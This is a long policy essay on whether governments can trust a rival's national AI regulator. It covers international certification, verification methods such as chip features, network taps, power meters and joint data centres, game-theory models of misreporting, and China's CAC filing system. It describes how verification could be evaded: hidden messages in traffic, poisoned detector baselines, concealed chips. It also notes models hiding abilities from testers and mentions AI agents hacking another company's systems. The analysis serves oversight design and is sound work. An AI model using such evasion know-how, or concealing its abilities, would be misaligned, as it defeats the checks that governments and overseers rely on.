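Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. The IAIO could therefore correctly certify China or the United States while a military laboratory there trained a model to carry out cyberattacks. The scientists' red lines make no such exception, and a suspicious government is likely to fear a rival's military programme most. The boundary could also be hard to enforce, because a company might train a licensed model and hand a copy to the armed forces, who could then train it further.

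The authors defend the exclusion mainly on practical grounds. Arms control is slow and often fails, and they do not want it to delay rules for companies, which do most of the advanced work. They note that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, and the US government about $3 billion. They also expect civilian rules to influence military practice, since armed forces use civilian technology, and monitoring methods developed for companies might later work for governments.

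A suspicious rival would gain more from an optional part of the scheme, a register of who owns advanced chips and where they are. If the register listed far more chips in a country than its licensed data centres reported, the IAIO would have reason to ask about the rest. But the IAIO would probably depend on Beijing for figures on chips made in China.

### When a great power rejects its grade

Russia's dispute with ICAO shows that a large state can keep its policy despite an adverse finding. In March 2022, a few weeks after invading Ukraine, the Russian government allowed airlines to register leased foreign aircraft in Russia without proof that the aircraft had left their previous register. The international aviation convention forbids dual registration. According to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022), Russia did not supply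 the evidence ICAO requested, and in June ICAO issued a significant safety concern. The Russian transport minister had already told legislators that Russia would not return the aircraft: "If we did, Russia would remain without aviation." Neither ICAO's finding nor the American downgrade of Russia's safety rating in April (FAA 2022) changed the policy.

Russia was still contesting the finding three years later. In *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), Russian officials called the decision political and complained that ICAO had made it without a separate on-site audit. They also said Russia's score of 80.69 percent from an audit in 2014 and 2015 was still valid.

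The high score is consistent with the safety concern because it measured how well Russia's aviation authority could do its job, and years later the government issued a decree that overrode the international rules. An AI auditor could likewise give a competent regulator a good grade shortly before its government ordered a breach of a red line.

ICAO also had evidence that the IAIO would probably lack. The aircraft were still on the Irish and Bermudan registers, and the authorities there published lists of them. Other governments reported that some were flying abroad with suspended airworthiness certificates. A model trained in secret would not appear on any foreign register.

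Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation. They suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, much as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and perhaps founding it outside the UN. They rely mainly on trade pressure, which probably helped with Thailand and Mexico. Mexico lost its top rating after the reassessment described in the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* and had regained it by 2025. Russia had more to lose by complying than by accepting the penalty. China and the United States could also hold out longer than most states because each has a very large domestic market.

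China might well call a bad grade political too. In September 2024, ministers from China and 17 other states condemned "unilateral coercive measures" in civil aviation, in a declaration that Russia now cites in its defence.

### Sound procedures, false results

An honest government's regulator can also pass a dangerous model. For example, a Chinese tester might ask a model to break into a simulated company network, give it poor tools and record that it failed. If the law required the test, the tester was qualified and the file was complete, an IAIO auditor would find nothing wrong without knowing that better tools would have changed the result. The leading companies hold much of that knowledge, and the firewall that makes the scheme acceptable to governments would keep some of it from the IAIO.

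Aviation had a similar failure when the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes. But aircraft inspectors at least have mature tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. If so, a regulator could follow the best available procedure and still be wrong, and auditing its procedures would not correct the mistake.

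Better auditing can solve part of the problem. *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that more than 110 ICAO auditors have had training on new questions about safety management, including how to tell a process that people use from one that exists only formally. ICAO's audits are infrequent, though. At its 2025 rate of 20 activities a year, it would need more than nine years to reach all 187 states once. Serkan Simitcioglu, a senior ICAO official, wants to explore time limits for old results. The IAIO could visit the few countries with frontier developers far more often, but a company may release several models between visits.

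Trager and colleagues offer two further safeguards. States could run their own assessments alongside the IAIO's, as the FAA does alongside ICAO's, or they could let the IAIO monitor companies directly. To support direct monitoring, they quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to a lift company's and doubted that people would have the same confidence in a sign saying the building's owner had done the inspection. But the IAIO would monitor companies only at their government's request, and Trager and colleagues expect China and the United States to build capable regulators of their own. These two governments have the most reason to doubt each other's certificates, yet they would be among the least likely to request IAIO monitoring.

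Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of models, and of their developers' security and governance, once training exceeds a compute threshold. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Specialists from another country might then notice that the tester's tools were poor, but they would need some of the access that Trager and colleagues wanted to keep within each country. The United States and China would also each have to let foreigners help decide whether their leading companies could continue development.

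## The view that only direct verification can be trusted

The auditors in Trager and colleagues' scheme would have little defence against a government that ordered a breach and had its regulator cover it up. Some verification researchers plan for such a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how Washington and Beijing could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They assume that a violator spends billions of dollars on AI, might spend billions more on defeating verification, and has first-rate hackers and physical possession of the chips. They want verification to make cheating far more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

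A certificate from such a state's own regulator is worthless as evidence. A government prepared to spend billions on deceiving foreigners can easily have one of its agencies sign a false statement. The regulator may not even have to lie, because other officials could show it a harmless model and keep it out of the building where the forbidden one runs. This conclusion follows from Scher and Thiergart's assumption, though they don't put it so bluntly.

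The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of the same work says that some of the methods would be overkill for domestic law, because companies are usually less adversarial than states and less willing to break rules. Checks that are good enough for a company could therefore fail badly against a government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a milder warning. It notes that the EU, the United States and China have all introduced oversight that relies on developers' own reports, and says that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

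The assumption that the state would be the violator may be wrong. Scher and Thiergart imagine that major future AI projects will involve the state, but in 2026 private companies still build the leading models in both countries. A company that breaks the rules usually has to deceive its own government too.

### What would replace the regulator's word

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. The inspecting state has to confirm that the declared computing work took place as described, that this work complied with the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A violator needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one.

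The table draws on the judgments of Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, whose *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is the longest study of the subject.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Inspectors count chips against a register, and cameras show whether anyone moves them | Technically possible now | Foreigners need to enter the data centres |
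| Features built into chips | The chip runs only approved system software and records what it did | At least two years for secure versions | Neither state can be sure that a finished chip has no hidden back door |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record coded traces of the data that passes | Perhaps several months to build, but nobody has shown them working at full scale | Operators may hide messages in ordinary traffic |
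| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show whether chip use adds up to the declared work | Needs more research | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Jointly verified data centre | Both states guard a building where software tests secret data | Construction could plausibly begin now | No publicly known defence against the strongest hackers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or contradict each other | Largely ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
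| National intelligence | Agencies search for hidden sites and false declarations | In use | Cannot follow all the computation inside a rival's data centres |

Some of these methods need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, that inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and an external link that can carry a model's text answers but is too slow for the group to join a large training run spread over many sites. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both states trust and check whether the results match.

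Harack and colleagues' main proposal is more ambitious. The inspected state would run its models in a data centre whose hardware both states had examined. The equipment would produce "cryptographic commitments", short strings that commit the inspected state to specific data without revealing it, and send them to the other state. Later the inspected state would bring the data to a second data centre, ideally in a neutral country, where the strings would prove it was the same data. The other state's tests would run there, and both governments would learn only the results. Each could read the testing software beforehand, but the test questions could stay secret, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them.

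If the software found something suspicious, human assessors could look at the data. The assessors would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues consider controls that range from a ban on working for AI companies to years of living in isolation. They admit that such isolation looks unworkable in most circumstances.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would require owners to switch off their chips if inspectors could not establish that the chips were doing only permitted work. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off.

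### How Harack and colleagues compare direct and indirect verification

Harack and colleagues briefly discuss the choice between direct and indirect verification, terms that correspond closely to direct access and indirect assurance. They mention national safety institutes as an example of an intermediary in indirect verification. Jurisdictional certification also counts as indirect, even though an international body would issue the certificate. They also describe peer certification, in which states send groups of experts to inspect each other's compliance.

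They expect the inspecting state to prefer direct verification because "it provides more reliable information", but they don't call indirect evidence worthless. The inspected state will probably prefer indirect verification, to protect its secrets. The rest of their study assumes direct verification, but they tell readers not to take this as a stance on the political question.

They also consider how certain the inspecting state has to be, and write that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles achieved fairly high certainty, but only after years of negotiation and by concentrating on one kind of activity. If a faultless system covered 80 percent of a state's computing hardware, they say, whether the other 20 percent mattered would depend on the purpose of the agreement. The gap might be tolerable if the purpose were to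 prevent the very largest training runs. It would be much more serious under the scientists' red line on cyberattacks, because a state could run a trained hacking model on a small part of the uncovered hardware.

States can become more certain by covering more hardware or running several independent checks at once, but this adds expense and delay and exposes more secrets. Harack and colleagues think that methods based on staff can't provide as much certainty as hardware might, because oversight of people doesn't scale as well. These differences weaken the case for accepting only direct verification. If governments can accept different degrees of certainty, they need a reason to exclude weaker evidence altogether.

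### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated verifiability as "very limited" at the time and "limited" even after those five years. Direct verification would therefore do little for the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported in November. They thought states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits.

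Experts disagree widely about the hardware. The UN board found estimates for verification between states ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms and concluded that those a treaty would need most are the least mature, including a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them.

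Devices outside the chip have come further, at least on paper. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway for all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, for everything that passed, and it would scrub the timing and address fields in which an operator could hide messages. Optical splitters would let each state watch the other's equipment, so they would not need a processor that both trusted. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks expose at least one is:

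1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but would not directly stop the work.

In the most recent experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which an operator inserted training between periods of permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

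However, the detector depended on honest reference recordings from the operator's own chip. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no false alarms that might have revealed the fault. The model was also tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it.

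Software that lets two parties run a test without seeing each other's data is closer to practical use. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, and thinks the method could work at scale today. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips. Harack thinks this is probably secure enough for commercial models, but would not trust it to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. He expects a more robust system to take a few more years.

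Hidden chips may be the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that most attention goes to monitoring known facilities. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI targeted only large sites, and it traced many more chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions still have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, the search for hidden facilities will fail before the other parts of verification do.

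Governments could practise on a narrower problem first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections and remote walkthroughs of data centres to check where exported chips have gone, partly as a trial for later AI agreements. But Harack and colleagues' five years assumed serious effort throughout, and the work published since consists largely of designs and small experiments.

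### What computing records leave out

Even a perfect record of computation would not show whether a model had crossed most of the scientists' red lines. If inspectors knew exactly how many operations the Chinese company in the earlier example had used to train its model, they could infer roughly how large the project was, but not whether the model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for ability. Baker and colleagues also warn that a limit on computation may not capture an aim such as preventing harmful capabilities.

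Verification methods differ in how much they reveal. A power meter may distinguish training from ordinary use, but the UN board points out that meters added to existing chips can't show what is being computed. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would help an auditor establish that the declared work happened, but they leave it to others to determine whether that work was allowed, so somebody still has to test the model.

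A foreign tester would face the same immature science of testing as a domestic one. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Direct verification would still let the inspecting state choose its own secret tests and confirm that the tested model was the one in use. Neither advantage would guarantee that the tests could expose a model that hid its abilities.

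Agents also make direct verification harder. Harack and colleagues concede that their scheme can't by itself verify computation that uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model can send and receive data through them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did their damage on someone else's systems, so a record of activity inside OpenAI's data centres would have been incomplete. Baker and colleagues concentrate on work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but accept that a frontier model might be dangerous at a much smaller scale.

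### Whether weak evidence is better than none

Supporters of domestic oversight can reply that it exists now, while the best direct methods are years away. The UN board suggests starting with other techniques, including self-reporting, because sophisticated chip mechanisms would take a few years. Scher and Thiergart would object that physical inspections are possible today and can often substitute for missing technology. But they assume strong political will for cooperation, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of admitting the other's inspectors.

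The sceptics' best answer is that weak evidence can create false confidence. A government reassured by a certificate might spend less on intelligence about the other country's laboratories, agree to hold back a domestic project, or put less money into better verification methods. If the certificate is false, that government is worse off than it would have been without it. Kimpson's corrupted detector shows how easily false confidence could arise, since its lack of alerts looked exactly like compliance from the outside.

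That example counts against direct verification too, because Kimpson was testing a direct method. Any evidence can mislead a government that trusts it too much. The remedy is to give a certificate the weight it deserves, which depends partly on how likely it is that the rival government is behind a breach, and to keep collecting other information. If a minister can't be relied on to do this, ignoring certificates altogether may be the safer rule.

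### The part these authors give to national regulators

Several of the same authors still give national regulators a role. Scher and Thiergart note that many of their mechanisms would also serve domestic regulation. The UN board describes a system in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out chips would check the notification before granting access. Harack and colleagues want governments to build their own collections of tests and keep some of them secret. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop technical capacity for verification together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, a call that IFP's report from that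 year examines.

Baker and colleagues suggest that domestic oversight could also help show whether a state backed a breach. They reason that a government should notice a violation on its own territory sooner than a foreign inspector would, and that the agreement could oblige it to report what it found. If inspectors later discovered an unreported violation, they would have grounds to suspect that the government was complicit. The inference would be weaker if the regulator's tests were poor, because an honest regulator might have missed the breach.

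## How much a certificate from a rival's regulator should change one's mind

Much of the disagreement over domestic oversight comes from different assumptions about who would break the rules. Sheehan considers governments that want their own models to be safe but may not know how to make them so. Trager and colleagues leave military projects out of their scheme and expect the serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where a regulator can hold a company to account. Scher and Thiergart plan for a government that cheats. They also differ on other matters, such as how much access a state would grant, but a certificate's value as evidence depends most on who would break the rules.

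### Two kinds of breach

Suppose the Chinese company in the earlier example trains its model to write software and does not notice that the model can also carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Beijing does not want a breach of the red line that it did not authorize, since criminals could use the model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. Its regulator therefore wants to find the ability as much as Washington does.

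If the security services had asked the company for that ability, the breach would be state-backed, and an official could tell the regulator to pass the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government might take the risk because the benefits of a more capable model go mainly to whoever develops it, while the danger of a catastrophe falls on everyone.

The regulator may never see the model, because civilian AI laws often exempt defence and national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds such exemptions across its sample, which does not include China or the United States. Any rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so an outsider can't tell whether they exist.

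### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. An American official would start with the chance of a breach before seeing the certificate, then compare how often the regulator certifies models that cross the line with how often it certifies models that comply. The certificate is reassuring only if the regulator passes the forbidden models less often. If *B* stands for a breach and *C* for a certificate, the chance of a breach given a certificate is:

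P(*B* | *C*) = P(*C* | *B*) × P(*B*) ÷ [P(*C* | *B*) × P(*B*) + P(*C* | not *B*) × P(not *B*)]

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose one model in ten crosses the line and the regulator certifies 95 percent of compliant models, refusing the rest by mistake. Out of 10,000 models, 9,000 comply, and 8,550 of those receive a certificate.

If all 1,000 breaches are unsanctioned and the regulator certifies 40 percent of them, 400 of the 8,950 certificates go to models that cross the line. A certificate then lowers the official's estimate of the risk from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. If all the breaches are state-backed and the regulator certifies 95 percent of them, the same rate as for compliant models, the estimate stays at 10 percent.

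If half the breaches are unsanctioned and half are state-backed, the regulator certifies 200 of the unsanctioned ones and 475 of the state-backed ones. A certificate then lowers the risk of a breach to about 7.3 percent, and state-backed breaches make up about 70 percent of that remaining risk.

| Breaches | Share of them certified | Risk after a certificate | Risk after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
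| All unsanctioned | 40% | 4.5% | 57% |
| All state-backed | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Half of each | 67.5% | 7.3% | 42% |

In the mixed case, the chance of an unsanctioned breach falls from 5 percent to 2.2 percent, while the chance of a state-backed one rises from 5 percent to 5.1 percent. Even if better tests let the regulator catch every unsanctioned breach, a certified model would still carry a risk of about 5.3 percent, all of it from state-backed breaches.

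Two officials can also read the same certificate correctly and disagree. If both first put the risk of a breach at 10 percent, an official who thinks nine in ten breaches would be state-backed should lower that estimate only to 9.5 percent, while one who puts the share at one in ten should lower it to 5.1 percent. Whether either change matters depends on the decision. If Washington would hold back one of its own projects only at a risk below 5 percent, neither revised estimate would change what it does.

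### Why poor tests look like a cover-up

The 40 percent in the example combines the regulator's skill with its independence. Suppose its tests detect a share *d* of breaches and it acts on a share *h* of those it detects. The share of breaches it certifies is then:

1 − *d* × *h*

An honest regulator whose tests detect 60 percent of breaches certifies the other 40 percent. If its tests detect only 30 percent, it certifies 70 percent. A regulator whose tests detect 60 percent but which suppresses half of its findings also certifies 70 percent. The risk after a certificate is about 7.6 percent in both of the 70 percent cases, and one can't tell from the certificate which regulator issued it.

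In the talks that Sheehan recommends, American specialists could get a better idea of *d* by questioning Chinese testers. They would learn much less about *h*, which depends on what happens after the tests.

A regulator with poor tests misses breaches wherever those tests are weak, so a tenth certificate based on the same tests adds little to the first. An official who treated the tests as independent, and multiplied the effect of each certificate, would become far too confident. A regulator under political control may be excellent on most models and fail only on the few that its government cares about. Its good record with ordinary chatbots would then be a poor guide to how it handles a model that the security services want.

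### What an interested regulator can credibly say

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a sender loses nothing by sending. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something that the receiver does not, when the receiver's response affects them both. It shows that a sender whose aims differ somewhat from the receiver's will not report the exact truth, only a range that contains it. The messages can be more informative when their preferences are more alike.

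A simple version of the model gives a sense of how quickly the information disappears. Suppose each model has a danger score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The foreign government wants its precautions to match the score, while the regulator would like them to be lower by an amount *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The largest number of grades, *N*, that the regulator can credibly use is the largest whole number for which:

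2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

If *b* is 0.01, the regulator can use seven grades. At 0.1 it can use only two, one for scores below 0.7 and one for scores above. At 0.25 or more it can use only one grade, so its reports contain no information about the score.

With two grades, a pass puts the score anywhere between 0 and 0.7, while a fail puts it between 0.7 and 1. The fail is more precise because this regulator wants foreigners to relax and has no reason to exaggerate the danger, which also makes an admission of failure more believable than a pass. The table shows a similar asymmetry when the breaches are unsanctioned, since a refusal raises the estimated risk from 10 percent to 57 percent, a much bigger change than a certificate produces.

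Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, notes Randall Calvert's related conclusion that a political adviser's advice is highly informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias. But Calvert's advisers, unlike governments, do not choose their words strategically. Beijing or Washington could admit small failures to make a later false certificate more convincing. An admission therefore deserves more weight when it does real damage, for example by stopping a leading company's main product, than when it concerns a minor firm.

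A record with no refusals is informative too. If the regulator in the example examined 20 models and all breaches were unsanctioned, it would refuse about two on average, and the chance of no refusals would be only about 11 percent. An unbroken run of passes could mean that developers fix their models before applying, or that the regulator never refuses anyone. Each further pass makes the second explanation more likely.

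*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, in which the sender can lie freely, with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If American officials could check every result that a Chinese regulator gave them, they could reasonably treat a missing result as a bad one, but a certificate without any results gives them nothing to check.

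### When the supervisor sides with the supervised

A regulator may also have its own interests. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argues that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top. A company might, for instance, offer an inspector a well-paid job in return for ignoring a bad result. So even when a company breaches a red line without its government's approval, the regulator will not necessarily side with the government.

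When a regulator helps hide a breach that the state did not back, its own government is also being cheated. That government can reward inspectors who report bad news, send a second team or dismiss the regulator's head. In a state-backed breach, the government is part of the collusion. The party being cheated is a foreign state that neither pays the regulator nor can dismiss it, so the people who arranged the collusion control the usual remedies for it.

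### Go-betweens

Kydd's paper gives a reason to doubt that finding someone neutral is enough. In his model, a mediator tells one side whether its opponent is likely to fight. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will always say that it is, because this encourages concessions, so the listener ignores the warning. The listener can believe only a mediator who shares some of its aims, because such a mediator would also say when no concession was needed.

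Kydd's examples are the Falklands in 1982 and Kosovo in 1999. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruling general that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with the British and the general did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin gave Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, a similar warning about NATO, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, although he cites a competing account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims.

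The auditor that Trager and colleagues propose could have the same problem as the neutral mediator. If its main aim were to preserve an agreement, it would have a reason to report that both sides were complying, and each side would have a reason to discount the report. But Kydd's model covers only a single exchange, and a permanent auditor would risk its reputation if a breach it had not reported were later discovered.

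Washington would more readily believe reassurance from a body that shared its fears, such as a British safety institute. But a British tester would probably know little about a Chinese company's unreleased models. Kydd thinks good mediators are rare for this reason. Haig judged the British well because he had worked with them for years, but those years also made him partial to them. China's own regulators are an extreme case because they have far better access than any outsider and far more reason to please Beijing. Too much loyalty to the listener is also a problem, because an ally that wanted the United States to race ahead might report Chinese breaches that had not happened.

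A rival's regulator can share the receiving state's interest in preventing a particular danger. If a Chinese regulator warned that criminals could use a certain model to attack banks anywhere, American officials would have little reason to distrust the warning. They should be more careful if the same regulator told them that no Chinese model could help the Chinese armed forces.

### Signals that cost something

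A government can also show its intentions by doing something that a cheat would be reluctant to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes credible signals as commitments that policymakers cannot back out of without political, reputational or financial loss. Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that states can reassure each other if the trustworthy ones are more willing than the untrustworthy to take risks for cooperation, and that the prospect of loss is not enough by itself.

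This condition excludes some impressive gestures, such as delaying a commercial launch. The violator that Scher and Thiergart describe might spend billions of dollars on deception, so it could easily afford a delay while its secret project continued elsewhere. Legal protection for employees who report violations costs less, but it would be much more dangerous for a government with something to hide. Approving a popular model is almost no evidence of compliance, because honest and dishonest governments both want the product on sale.

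Suppose, again as an illustration, that honest governments are three times as likely as cheating ones to protect such employees. If a government with a certified model protects them, the risk in the mixed case falls from 7.3 percent to about 4.0 percent. The whole reduction is in the state-backed part, which the certificate could not reduce. Such signals therefore complement a certificate, and Scher and Thiergart accept that measures too weak to rely on alone can be useful in combination.

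The theory has some experimental support. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory tests of Kydd's model that strongly supported the predicted direction of the effects. The tests don't establish how large the effect is between governments, and the factor of three above is a guess.

### A government that avoids looking

One kind of breach is hard to classify as either state-backed or unsanctioned. A government may suspect that its leading company's model crosses a red line and prefer not to find out. It never orders a false certificate, but it might give the regulator too few staff or let the company choose the tests. Trager and colleagues warn that international competition could lead states to weaken their rules to give their own firms an advantage. The breach counts as unsanctioned because the government does not know of it, but the government also does not want the regulator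 to find it, as is usually true of state-backed breaches.

In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) draw a similar distinction between a supervisor that agrees to misreport what it found and one that accepts payment not to monitor. They show that the supervisor's employer can ignore the second type of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Tests for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models are neither cheap nor dependable, so a foreign government should take seriously the risk that a regulator is paid not to monitor.

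It can affect a certificate as much as deliberate lying does. Suppose all breaches are unsanctioned, but the regulator runs its serious tests on only half of the models that cross the line. It certifies 40 percent of those it tests properly and 95 percent of the others, or 67.5 percent overall. The risk of a breach after a certificate is then 7.3 percent, the same as in the mixed case. When weighing a certificate, the degree to which the government wants the regulator to find a breach matters more than what the government knows.

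The distinction between a cover-up and neglect still helps a foreign government decide what other evidence to look for. A cover-up leaves failed tests and people who know about them, so a defector or an intercepted message could expose it. A government that never looked for violations has no such secret to leak, but its regulator may be willing to say which tests it ran and how many people it employs. An international auditor could then notice that the testing or staffing was inadequate. Auditing a state's oversight system should therefore be better at detecting neglect than a cover-up ordered from above.

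An unsanctioned breach can also become a state-backed one. If an honest regulator finds that a company's model can break into foreign networks, it will probably tell ministers, who may decide to keep the ability. The breach is then state-backed, even though the regulator did exactly what the foreign government hoped it would. Competent testing makes accidents less likely to go unnoticed, but it also helps a government identify which of its companies' models would make good weapons.

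## What China's filing and assessment system checks

If Chinese officials cited a domestic approval to US officials, they would most likely cite a completed filing and the security assessment behind it. That should reassure the US officials only if the assessment could have found a breach of the agreed red lines. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that runs the filing and assessment system, built it mainly to control what people read and share online.

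### From self-assessment to public listing

Three regulations form the legal basis. The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022 and requires providers to file details of an algorithm within ten working days of offering it. A regulation on "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI, repeated the requirement late that year, and the Interim Measures of July 2023 applied it to generative AI services. All three also require a security assessment, and both duties apply only to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

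In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a process stricter than the simple registration it appears to be on paper. Bit Wise spoke in the spring of 2024 to Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it. The lawyers described a second, much harder filing for generative AI that had developed alongside the original.

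Suppose the Chinese company in the earlier example wants to offer its model to the public as a chatbot. It first files the algorithm, which is largely a formality. It then tests the chatbot against a technical standard and sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials accounts to try the chatbot before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Once the central CAC accepts the filing, the provincial office announces it, and the CAC adds it to a national list.

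The lawyers disagreed about who tests the models. Some thought provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought the offices only forwarded documents. A few said the CAC had outsourced the testing, but Bit Wise could not find out to whom. An American official reading a Chinese filing may therefore not know who examined the model.

Specialists also disagree about whether the procedure amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reports that lawyers have seen many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, as a licensing authority would. The lawyers' accounts mostly support Sheehan, since officials can keep a chatbot offline for as long as they like. But companies can't formally fail. They keep adjusting a model until it passes or they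 give up, and the CAC publishes only the successes.

According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, up from 190 in August 2024. Another 955 products had gone through a lighter registration with local offices, which is open to applications that run on a model that has already been filed.

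In September and October the CAC accepted 133 filings, more than two a day. Provincial offices and contractors may share the work, but experts can need weeks of testing to find a dangerous ability, and this pace leaves little time for that. One of the lawyers had already told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models.

The same notice records just one change to an existing filing in those two months. Companies update their models far more often than that, so most updates evidently do not lead to a new public entry. Under the technical standard, the company itself reassesses its model after an important update. A foreign government could therefore hold a genuine certificate for a version the company has since replaced.

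### What the test questions cover

The first technical standard for these assessments was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that this version already listed 31 risks in five groups.

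Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and keeps that number. The full text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists the risks as follows.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
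| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 20 |

A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and refresh it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. They run this test twice, once with human reviewers and once with automated tools.

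Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

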